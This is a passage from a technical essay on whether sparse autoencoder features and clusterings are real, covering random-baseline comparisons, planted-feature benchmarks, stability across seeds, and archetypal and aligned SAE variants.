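- In a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can move, but only while their cosine similarity with the starting values stays at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.)
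- In a *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine which inputs activate a feature stay random. The SAE learns the activation threshold and the directions.

If a score reflects what the SAE has learned, a fully trained SAE should score much higher than these baselines. But in the main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the trained SAE, 0.69 on sparse probing against 0.72, and 0.73 on causal editing against 0.72.

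Sparse probing here uses a single feature for each label. Causal editing takes a sentence about Paris, swaps some of the features of "Paris" for those of "Tokyo", and checks whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit changes one fact and how well it leaves the others unchanged.

However, the headline figures come from different baselines. The next table gives results for one SAE design with 160 active features, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs. Where Korznikov and colleagues tried two kinds of random start, the table includes only the kind they used for their main results.

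| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but falls well behind on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the opposite. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons of this kind, across two SAE designs, two language models and three layers. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on single-feature probing and in 20 on causal editing. The non-significant results don't prove equality, since three runs can miss a modest difference.

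Each scale also needs its own baseline. Guessing scores 0.50 on probing, but Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.65 at the same layer using single coordinates of the raw activations, without an SAE. Compared with that 0.65, the trained SAE gains 0.07, the frozen decoder gains 0.04, and the frozen encoder gains nothing. On causal editing, an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would get a zero for the fact it should have changed and a one for the facts it should have left alone. At layer 19 of the same model, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so their agreement there mostly shows that hardly any edit worked.

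All this makes "match" too strong a word for the results, but someone who saw only a probing accuracy of 0.69 still couldn't tell that the directions in the dictionary were random. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of features, a few will line up with almost any human label by chance, and the probe picks the best one.

### How random is a soft-frozen SAE?

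Of the baselines, the soft-frozen decoder learns the most and gives the closest match on interpretability and editing. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it can't have found the model's true directions. They calculate that the chance of a given direction lying within reach of any of the 73,728 random starting points is less than one in $10^{315}$.

That calculation concerns directions that an SAE could match exactly. A feature can track a concept without pointing straight at it. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start $r$ can have the form

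$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. The SAE can choose $u$ freely, so it can give the feature a similarity of about 0.6 with nearly any concept it likes. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A value of 0.6 is thirty times that, which leaves plenty of room for learning.

Tightening the limit is therefore a useful check. Raising the required similarity to 0.95 shrinks the freely chosen part from 0.6 to 0.31. Explained variance then fell from 0.79 to 0.69, probing from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. The small changes in probing and editing support the complaint that these scores barely depend on the directions, although the freely chosen part, at 0.31, is still about fifteen times the chance level.

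In both baselines that freeze the decoder, the encoder still learns without restriction. The interpretability score depends on which passages activate a feature, and the encoder determines that. A feature with a trained encoder can therefore be expected to have an intelligible pattern of activation, whatever its direction in the decoder. The frozen encoder is the more demanding null model for this score, and it did much worse than the trained SAE, which shows that the score does depend on what the encoder has learned. Only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7, compared with an average of 0.90 for the trained SAE.

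The result matters more for people who rely on the directions themselves, for instance by adding one to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that ordinary SAEs reach most of their final accuracy very early. After 5 per cent of training, one SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, against 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their random starting values. If directions can do their job in reconstruction while they remain largely random, good reconstruction is no reason to believe in them. (It might also help to explain why SAEs with different seeds learn different features.)

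### Planting features to see whether an SAE finds them

A null model shows how high a score can go when the data have no structure, but not whether a method finds structure that exists. To test that, researchers plant known features in artificial data, as Korznikov and colleagues did with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions.

TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every activation, did best in that test. When all directions were equally common, it found nearly all of them, while the other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) found almost none. BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of features over a batch, found 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8, although its explained variance was 0.67. By chance, the similarity to the nearest of 3,200 random directions would be about 0.35. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's strict limit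 leaves less room to reconstruct the data from the wrong features.

These artificial features occur independently of one another, unlike real concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) offer a more realistic test in *SynthSAEBench*, where features are correlated and arranged in hierarchies. They describe the test as a lower bound. Its data are sums of directions by construction, so an SAE that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on a real language model. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four designs on it, TopK again did best. With 20 active features, the average similarity between a true direction and its nearest match was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other designs.

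In this more realistic test, explained variance ranked the four designs in the same order as their recovery of true directions, with TopK at 0.90, JumpReLU at 0.84, BatchTopK at 0.80 and Matryoshka at 0.77. In the simpler test with rare features, all four had scored 0.71. So explained variance distinguishes between designs only in some cases, and on a real model nobody can tell which case applies.

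TopK's advantage may not carry over to real models. On Gemma, its frozen versions came about as close to its fully trained version as the other designs' frozen versions did to theirs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success was an artefact of the simple artificial data, which goes further than the evidence. The Gemma comparison shows only that no advantage appears in the usual scores. If those scores can't be used to tell whether an SAE has found the true directions, they can't be used to show that TopK has failed to find them.

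Planted features can test the scores as well as the SAEs. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data from *SynthSAEBench* and checked whether those with better scores had also recovered the planted features better. Sparse probing did reasonably well on labels that combine several planted features. Its rank correlation with the recovery of true directions was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on how many features the probe could use and whether the SAE was large enough to hold them all. Near its maximum, the score no longer distinguishes better SAEs from worse ones. Nearly every SAE identified single planted features with more than 99 per cent accuracy, although the average match between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

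Another measure from the same benchmark, spurious correlation removal (SCR), did badly. SCR starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as only male professors and female nurses. It deletes the features most closely related to gender and measures how much the classifier then relies on profession. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true directions, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When 500 features were deleted, better SAEs tended to get worse scores (a correlation of −0.64).

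### Measures that do separate trained models from random ones

Karvonen and colleagues used their own benchmark to repeat the comparison between a trained and an untrained network, on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The SAEs from the trained network were clearly better on sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly better on interpretability. The SAEs from the untrained network scored better on targeted probe perturbation, which measures whether deleting the features for one class leaves classifiers for other classes unharmed.

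This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that no SAE score can detect learning, but half of the evidence comes from SCR. SCR failed on planted features, and Chanin found that it fell during training on two of four SAEs at a standard setting. Since SCR can fall as an SAE learns, a higher SCR score for the trained network is weak evidence. Karvonen and colleagues also caution that they designed the measures for comparing SAEs on one model, and that classifiers start from a lower accuracy on a random network.

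The sparse probing result is sounder, but part of it has nothing to do with SAEs. A classifier that reads the whole raw activation is 94 per cent accurate on the trained network and 84 per cent accurate on the random one, because the trained network holds more information about professions and languages in a form that a classifier can use. An SAE could therefore show a gap between the two networks even if it passed this information along without organising it well.

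Using a random network as the null model helps to show whether a score depends on what the network learned, while using a frozen SAE helps to show whether it depends on what the SAE learned. Sparse probing does well in the comparison with a random network but poorly in the comparison with a frozen decoder. This suggests that it detects knowledge in the network more reliably than it detects whether the dictionary has divided that knowledge correctly.

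### What follows when a null model fails

A null model usually makes several assumptions at once. If a clustering or a dictionary clearly beats the null model, that shows only that at least one of these assumptions is false, not that the categories are real.

The gap statistic's null model assumes that the points fill a box. If points spread evenly around an unbroken ring of radius 1 are compared with a filled square, the gap is −0.41 for one group, −0.36 for two, about 0.6 for nine and about 1.2 for sixteen. It keeps rising because dividing a ring into short arcs reduces the spread within groups faster than dividing a filled square does. With enough points, the rule for choosing the number of groups will never choose one. The statistic has detected the hole in the middle, which makes the null model false, but the ring still has no separate groups.

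A similar thing can happen with selective inference, which tests whether two groups have the same true mean. A gradual change is enough to make the means differ. If cells mature steadily from one state to another, the early half and the late half differ, and a correct test will detect the difference given enough data, even though there may be no point at which one cell type ends and another begins. The simulated populations of Grabski and colleagues make it less likely that a gradient will be mistaken for separate types, but only to the extent that the model of a single population allows for such a gradient.

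The usual remedy is to try stricter null models, each of which keeps more of the ordinary structure of the data. For example, at layer 12 the trained SAE had an explained variance of 0.85. The frozen decoder reached 0.43 with directions drawn evenly from all possible ones, and 0.57 with random directions that followed the overall spread of the activations. So a third of the trained SAE's apparent advantage came from matching that spread, which depends on averages and correlations and requires no categories. The same change lowered the frozen encoder's score from 0.48 to 0.11, so a more realistic baseline isn't always a stricter one.

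A continuous structure could beat even the strictest of these baselines, just as distinct categories could, because the baseline is random. Suppose a network represented the time of day as a position on a ring. An SAE could divide that ring among 12, 24 or 100 features, each covering one stretch. Each feature would have a clear description, predict labels well and do better than a random direction. The SAE would have found what the network learned about time, but the size of its dictionary would set the boundaries between features. Ruling this out requires a continuous null model, such as points spread along a curve fitted to the data, and a score that responds to gaps rather than to shape.

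## The view that clusters must reappear when the analysis is repeated

A second SAE with a different random start may well divide the ring of times in other places, and comparing the two would show that the boundaries are arbitrary. Many researchers therefore expect a clustering, like any experiment, to give the same result when someone repeats it. They call this property stability.

A stability test is attractive partly because it needs no formula for a good group. The silhouette favours compact groups, whereas a stability test can be done with any algorithm by running it twice. Von Luxburg (2010) describes the idea in *Clustering stability* as letting the algorithm determine what the groups look like and checking only that it finds them reliably.

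Stability also seems to offer a way of choosing the number of groups, $k$. In an example from von Luxburg and Ben-David's *Towards a Statistical Theory of Clustering*, the data contain three groups and the algorithm has to return four. It must split one of the three, and which one it splits may change from sample to sample. With $k=3$ it doesn't have to split any of them. The same paper points out an obvious weakness. An algorithm that ignores the measurements and always returns the same grouping is perfectly stable, even if it only sorts a hospital's patients by odd and even record numbers.

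### Measuring stability

Most methods follow the same steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the data, for example by drawing random subsamples or adding a little noise.
2. Cluster every copy into $k$ groups.
3. Measure how much each pair of clusterings differs.
4. Average these differences to get the instability for that $k$.
5. Do the same for other values of $k$ and prefer the one with the lowest instability.

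The third step needs some care, because algorithms number their groups arbitrarily and group 1 in one run may be group 2 in the next. The minimal matching distance deals with this by trying every way of pairing the groups and keeping the best:

$$d(C, C') = \min_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : C(x_i) \neq \pi(C'(x_i)) \,\}.$$

Here $\pi$ renames the groups of the second clustering, and $d$ is the smallest share of items that change group across all possible renamings.

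Two subsamples also contain different items. Ben-Hur, Elisseeff and Guyon, in *A stability based method for discovering structure in clustered data*, use overlapping subsamples and compare the clusterings only on the items that both subsamples contain. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) describe the procedure as drawing 100 pairs of subsamples and scoring each pair with a measure such as the Jaccard index. The Jaccard index is the number of pairs of items that both clusterings put in the same cluster, divided by the number that at least one of them puts in the same cluster. For the two partitions of the points 0, 1, 4, 5, 20 and 21, the index is 3/7, or 0.43.

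In *Stability-Based Validation of Clustering Solutions*, Lange, Roth and colleagues (2004) treat this as a prediction problem. They cluster two separate samples, train a classifier on the groups from the first, and count how often its predictions for the second sample differ from that sample's own clustering. They divide this disagreement by the amount random labels would produce, so that they can compare different numbers of clusters, $k$.

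To compute prediction strength, Tibshirani and Walther cluster two halves of the data separately. For each cluster in the second half, they compute the share of member pairs that the centroids from the first half would also put together. The prediction strength is the lowest of these shares, so one unreliable cluster is enough to lower it. The user picks the largest number of clusters, $k$, for which it stays above roughly 0.8.

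The results of all these methods depend on how much the copies differ from the original data. Small subsamples or heavy noise can destroy real groups, while tiny changes leave every clustering the same. Instability also tends to rise with $k$ even when the data have no clusters, so some researchers divide it by the instability of unclustered reference data. In von Luxburg's experience this correction often makes no difference, but she knew of no thorough comparison of the methods.

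### Stable for the wrong number of groups

In 2006 two of the researchers who had argued for stability published a much more sceptical analysis with a third, *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál studied how algorithms that look for the partition that minimises some error, such as k-means, behave as the sample grows.

The error of a partition on a large sample is close to its error on the whole population. If one partition has the lowest error in the population, and only partitions close to it have nearly as low an error, the algorithm will find nearly the same partition on every large sample, and the instability will fall to zero as samples grow. If several different partitions share the lowest error because of a symmetry in the data, the partition it finds will vary with the random sample, and the instability will stay above zero. Both results hold whether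 or not $k$ is the right number of groups.

For example, suppose the data form three tight groups of equal size at 0, 4 and 20 on a line, and k-means is run with $k=2$. Merging the groups at 0 and 4 adds an average squared error of 2.7, while merging those at 4 and 20 adds 42.7. K-means will therefore choose the first merger on every sample of reasonable size, so $k=2$ is stable although there are three groups. If the groups are instead at 0, 10 and 20, both mergers add 16.7, and the middle group joins whichever outer group is slightly smaller or closer in the sample. The clusterings of two samples will then place the middle group differently half the time. That group is a third of the data, so the instability is about 0.17. The stability of $k=2$ thus depends on how the three groups are spaced.

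The same can happen when $k$ is too large. In an example from Ben-David and colleagues, the points fill the stretches from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, and k-means has to find three groups. If each stretch holds exactly half of the points, it may split either one. If the right-hand stretch holds slightly more, splitting it reduces the error more, and a large enough sample will reveal this. With 49 per cent of the population on the left and 51 per cent on the right, the approximate figures are:

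| Points in each sample | Samples in which the right stretch is split | Pairs of samples that split the same stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

More data makes the test less useful here. A researcher with 100 points would find $k=3$ unstable and correctly reject it, but with 100,000 points would find it almost perfectly stable.

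Points spread evenly from 0 to 1 are a still simpler case. For every $k$, the partition into $k$ equal pieces is the only one with the lowest k-means error. In large samples k-means is therefore stable whether $k$ is 2 or 17, although the points form no groups. Ben-David and colleagues expect few real datasets to be perfectly symmetric, and conclude that stability is not suitable for choosing $k$.

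### The defence for real samples and real algorithms

von Luxburg later came to what she calls a cautiously optimistic view. The 2006 theorem describes an ideal algorithm with unlimited data, and she argues that real analyses differ from this ideal in two ways that make stability informative again.

The first difference is that the boundary between two groups moves a little from sample to sample, which she calls jittering. When k-means with $k=2$ divides the evenly filled line, the boundaries from two samples of 100 points are about 0.033 apart on average, so about 3.3 per cent of the line changes sides. With 10,000 points, the figure is 0.33 per cent. The instability goes to zero, as the theorem requires, but multiplied by the square root of the sample size it stays at 0.33. If the data consisted of two groups with an empty gap between them, small movements of the boundary would affect no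 points, and the product would go to zero. The product can therefore be used to distinguish the two cases in large samples, where the instability itself is close to zero in both.

In general, a moving boundary affects many points only if it runs through a crowded region. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved that the share of the data close to the boundaries sets an upper limit on instability. High instability is therefore a sign that the algorithm has cut through a dense region, as it must when $k$ is too large. Low instability is weaker evidence that the boundaries avoid dense regions, because Ben-David and von Luxburg also found cases where a boundary runs through a dense region and hardly moves. A clustering can also be stable when $k$ is too small, because the boundary may well lie in an empty gap, as it does when k-means merges the groups at 0 and 4.

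This suggests looking for the largest stable $k$, as prediction strength does, rather than the most stable one. But with enough data, a fixed threshold of 0.8 would accept two groups, and probably many more, where there are none. With 10,000 points in each half, two groups on the evenly filled line have a prediction strength of about 0.99.

The second difference is that k-means often gets stuck in a solution that isn't the best one. Its starting centres are random, and different starts can make it jump between very different partitions. Von Luxburg thinks these jumps contribute more to the instability seen in practice than jittering does. Suppose the data form two well-separated bell curves on a line, and $k=3$. With a sensible rule for choosing the starting centres, each curve gets at least one, and the third is about equally likely to land in either. The centres then stay in the curves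 where they started. So k-means splits the left curve in about half of the runs and the right curve in the others, while with $k=2$ it finds the same two groups nearly every time. A slight difference in the size of the curves is enough to make the ideal algorithm stable, but it needn't stop k-means from jumping.

Oddly, the test works because the algorithm is imperfect. Many programs run k-means from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest error, which brings k-means closer to the ideal algorithm. This is good practice for finding a partition, but it tends to remove the jumps that would have revealed a wrong $k$.

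Von Luxburg finds that when $k$ is too small, minor details determine whether the clustering is stable. In her example, three round groups lie in a plane, with one pair 10 apart and another 14 apart. If all three are the same size, k-means with $k=2$ nearly always merges the closer pair. If one group in the closer pair is three times as large as each of the others, k-means sometimes merges one pair and sometimes the other, because merging a large group adds more to the k-means error and so offsets part of the advantage of being close. So $k=2$ looks stable in the first dataset and unstable in the second, though both have three groups in the same places.

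The proof about jumps covers only two bell curves on a line. Von Luxburg expects the result to hold more widely only when the groups are compact and there are about ten of them rather than a hundred. With many groups, each boundary contributes little to the total, and the starting rule is more likely to miss a group. She calls whether a dataset contains 100 or 105 clusters a "pretty useless" question.

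### Matching the features of two dictionaries

SAE dictionaries are far beyond that limit, with tens of thousands of entries or more. Researchers who test their stability usually train several SAEs on the same activations in the same order and change only the seed, rather than drawing new data. This measures jumps caused by the random start but not jitter caused by sampling.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) had to match the features of two SAEs before comparing them, because an SAE lists its features in no particular order. They measured the cosine similarity between every feature of one SAE and every feature of the other, then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity.

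This method can give different pairs from matching each feature to its nearest counterpart, because two features can't share a counterpart. Suppose feature A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Both A features are closest to B1. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total similarity of 1.0. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65, so the algorithm chooses those pairs. In practice the two methods differ little, because most features are still paired with their nearest neighbour.

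Paulo and Belrose paired the features twice, once by their directions in the encoder and once by their directions in the decoder. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. Two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are still 46 degrees apart, so shared features need not be identical. But the threshold is far above chance. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the nearest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.15.

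Two SAEs of that size, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more features could be active at once, and rose with longer training. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight.

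Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but an intelligible feature can easily be missing from a particular run. This is a serious problem for anyone reassured by the lack of a deception feature, because another seed might have produced one.

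Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features that the model uses. They seem right that it isn't a complete list, because two runs would agree if training reliably found one. But their result doesn't show that no such list exists, since training may fail to find it. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the true directions were known exactly, and most of the SAEs missed more than 90 per cent of them. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the many local optima of SAE training. K-means has the same difficulty, which is why its clusters can change from run to run.

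### Different features, same subspace

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For each feature in one SAE, they estimated the chance of reappearing as the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own.

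The average was about 0.75, but few features were near it. About 52 per cent, which Gerasimov and colleagues call stable, reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs. About 10 per cent, which they call unstable, reappeared in at most 5 per cent of the runs. Their figures look better than those of Paulo and Belrose, partly because the SAEs are smaller and the criterion uses only the decoder.

The design of the SAE also matters:

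| Design | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on the weights | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU design, the oldest of these, is by far the most stable but reconstructs the activations less well. The last two rows have the same explained variance, yet one has three times as many unstable features as the other, so reconstruction quality does not predict stability here. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features in the main TopK design, but that share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

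Unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases and groups of related meanings. Removing unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them.

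It would be natural to dismiss them as noise, but they may reflect something that every run finds and describes differently. Imagine that one SAE learns three directions at right angles, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another learns

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2).$$

These three directions are also at right angles to one another. The highest similarity between a direction in the first set and one in the second is 0.67, so by the usual threshold the SAEs have no feature in common. But the two sets are different axes for the same three-dimensional space, and combinations of either set can reach every point in it if the weights may be negative.

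To see whether something similar happens in GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues took the unstable features of one SAE and found the few directions that best summarise them. Those directions summarised the unstable features of other SAEs almost as well. They also trained a simple classifier on one SAE to tell unstable features from the rest by their directions, and it worked nearly as well on another SAE. The unstable features therefore tend to lie in the same region of the space in every run.

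By a measure called effective rank, the unstable features use about 60 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. Two subspaces that each fill most of a space will overlap a good deal by chance. The agreement on the leading few directions is better evidence because chance would produce very little of it, though some of those directions may be the ones in which all activations vary most.

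An artificial example shows that the proposed mechanism can work. Gerasimov and colleagues generated data in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions. Eighty could point anywhere, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly, but a feature for one of the twenty had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing, even though those directions were real in the sense that they had generated the data. The SAEs recovered the plane itself fairly consistently. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises in this way.

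A researcher could respond by trusting only the space and not the individual features within it. This would be enough to remove a whole topic from the activations, but not to find out whether the model distinguishes a lie from a mistake, if both fall in the same unstable region.

Another response is to keep the features that recur in most runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the most reproducible ones. After brief training, it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable features. But the training also made some features less reproducible. The training objective rewards reconstruction, and some unstable directions apparently improve it.

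### Agreement that comes from a shared start

Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs in 2025 to reduce instability between runs. The method first runs k-means on the activations. Each direction in the dictionary must then be a weighted average of the resulting centroids, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, apart from a small permitted deviation. This keeps the directions close to actual data. Fel and colleagues reported that the resulting dictionaries agreed much better from run to run.

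Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found another explanation for the agreement. In the original experiments, every run used the same centroids and began with them as its dictionary. The dictionaries were therefore identical before training, while the ordinary SAEs in the comparison started from different random directions.

To separate the two effects, Brzozowski and Chung trained an ordinary SAE that also started from the centroids but was free to move away from them. They measured instability as one minus the average similarity after Hungarian matching, so 0 means identical dictionaries. The vision data came from DINOv2, an image model, and the language data from Pythia-160M.

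| SAE | Instability, vision | Explained variance, vision | Instability, language | Explained variance, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

With a shared start, the dictionaries agreed much more without the archetypal constraint (third row) than with it, and the constraint also harmed reconstruction. Comparing only the first two rows would wrongly suggest that the constraint makes SAEs more stable.

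Brzozowski and Chung also gave archetypal SAEs different random starts and followed pairs of runs through training. The average distance from a direction to its nearest counterpart in the other run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while for ordinary SAEs it reached 0.17. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, meaning that two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, meaning that runs with different starts move towards each other. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data lead the runs to a common result, since using the same seed twice gives perfect stability.

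von Luxburg's defence of stability leads to the same conclusion from the other side. In her account, random starts are useful because they reveal that an algorithm has several solutions to choose from. A shared start makes the choice in advance and hides it.

The measure of similarity can also produce false agreement. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two directions measured from the origin, and activations often lie far from the origin. The points $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have a similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, $(10,0)$, turns them into $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, which have a similarity of −1. For the centroids from Pythia, subtracting the average activation lowered the mean similarity from 0.36 to almost zero. Brzozowski and Chung made this correction in the experiments above, but found no sign of it in the public code for archetypal SAEs.

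Their tests cover only pictures of rabbits and one layer of a small language model, with no search for better settings, so the constraint might have a larger effect elsewhere. Even if it does, a comparison in which only one side has a shared starting point could not show it.

### Constraining the encoder instead

In a second paper, the same researchers propose a different remedy. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, start from the relation between a feature's encoder direction $w$ and its decoder direction $d$. Suppose an activation consists of this one feature with weight $z$, so that $x = z\,d$. Leaving out the constant terms, the encoder computes

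$$w \cdot x = z\,(w \cdot d),$$

which equals the correct weight $z$ only if $w \cdot d = 1$. Ordinary training does not require this. In the SAEs that Brzozowski and Chung examined, many features had a value near 1 and many others a value near 0. Features near 1 were more likely to turn up in a second, larger SAE, with a correlation of 0.65 between the two measures.

Aligned training forces the value to be 1 for every feature. The SAE learns a free vector $a$ and computes the encoder direction from it:

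$$w = a + \frac{1 - a \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\, d.$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $d$ gives $w \cdot d = 1$, whatever $a$ is. On Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of about 65,000 features, SAEs trained this way agreed better across seeds than ordinary ones throughout training. They also reconstructed the activations better in most comparisons. Since the runs had different random starts, the better agreement is stabilisation in the sense of the archetypal study.

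Some of the improvement may come from having fewer dead features, which are features that never activate. Ordinary SAEs contain them, and about 20 per cent of the features were dead in the smaller ReLU dictionaries. Training does little to move the direction of a dead feature, so it is unlikely to match a feature in another run. Aligned training leaves almost no dead features, which would raise the average similarity even if the remaining features matched no better than before. Comparing only the features that activate would show how much of the improvement this explains.

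### Stable effects without stable features

Even if repeated runs find different features, the features from each run might do the same things. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) make this argument in *PHYSSAE* for physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve equations such as the one for how heat spreads. They trained three networks for each of six problems and three SAEs for each network, each with 512 features in a 128-dimensional space.

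The dictionaries hardly matched. After Hungarian matching, the average similarity was 0.35, and only 1.5 per cent of features had a similarity above 0.7. By chance, the nearest of 512 random directions in 128 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.27 to a given feature.

Patil and colleagues then removed one feature at a time from the network's activations and recorded where the solution changed. For the heat equation, 80 per cent of the effect of removing a feature fell, on average, within 16.5 per cent of the region of space and time that the network covers. For directions found by principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the same share of the effect was spread over 70 per cent of the region. They report that this concentration is stable across seeds even though the features are not, and conclude that it is a property of the network,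 not of any particular SAE.

The evidence does not support that conclusion well. They call the effect stable across seeds of the physics networks, but the features differed across seeds of the SAEs. They also report that the variation between networks is below 0.05 for four of the six problems, but the standard deviations in their main results range from 0.11 to 0.33.

There is also a reason to expect concentrated effects from any SAE in this setting. The activations come from the last layer before the output, and the output is a weighted sum of them. Removing a feature with weight $z$ and direction $d$ therefore changes the solution at each point by

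$$\Delta u = z\,(W_{\text{out}}\, d),$$

where $W_{\text{out}}$ holds the weights of that sum. The term in brackets is the same at every point, so the effect is concentrated exactly where the feature is active. Training an SAE forces its features to be inactive most of the time, while principal components are nonzero almost everywhere. The stable concentration could thus come from the sparsity penalty that all the SAEs share.

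The general idea is still plausible, and Gerasimov and colleagues' subspaces suggest how it could work. If two sets of features span the same space, removing either whole set has the same effect. One could test this directly by taking several SAEs trained on the same network, removing the features in each that best track a shock wave, and comparing the changes in the solution.

### What repetition can support

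Repeated runs are most useful for claims that something is absent. Suppose each run independently has a 25 per cent chance of finding a feature. One SAE will miss it 75 per cent of the time, but ten SAEs will all miss it only about 6 per cent of the time. If each run has only a 5 per cent chance of finding the feature, twenty SAEs will still all miss it 36 per cent of the time. Searching a single SAE for signs of deception is therefore a weak test, which a researcher can improve considerably by training more SAEs.

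Agreement is also evidence about the network. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their test on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although many descriptions still scored well. A feature that reappears is therefore less likely to be an accident of the seed or something that any random network would produce.

But repeated runs can reproduce the same mistake. If every SAE merges two concepts that always occur together, the merged feature will reappear each time. And if a design tends to find only the common directions, as most did in Korznikov and colleagues' test, it might well find the same ones again with new seeds. Such SAEs could have closely matching features and still lack most of what they were supposed to find.

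Changing the seed leaves everything else the same, including the text, the dictionary size and the training objective. Gerasimov and colleagues also kept the order of the training text the same in all 96 runs. A feature that reappears in all of them does not depend on the random start, but it may still depend on that text or on the choice of 16,384 features. Only runs that vary those too could rule this out.

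## The view that clusters must be tested by what they predict or cause

Sorting a hospital's patients by odd and even record numbers gives the same two groups every time, but a patient's group doesn't help predict how they will respond to a drug. Some researchers therefore look for evidence outside the data that produced the groups. They trust a grouping if it helps predict something new or, in a neural network, if altering a group has effects that altering an arbitrary group does not.

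### Scoring a clustering by a further task

Seldin and Tishby (2009), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Formulation of Clustering Objectives*, argue that nobody clusters data for its own sake. They propose scoring a clustering by how much it helps solve some further task, which lets researchers compare clusterings from algorithms with different objectives. Earlier work had applied the idea to co-clustering, which groups the rows and columns of a table at the same time. A film service, for instance, could hide some of its ratings, group its viewers and films in several ways, and keep the grouping that best predicts the hidden ratings.

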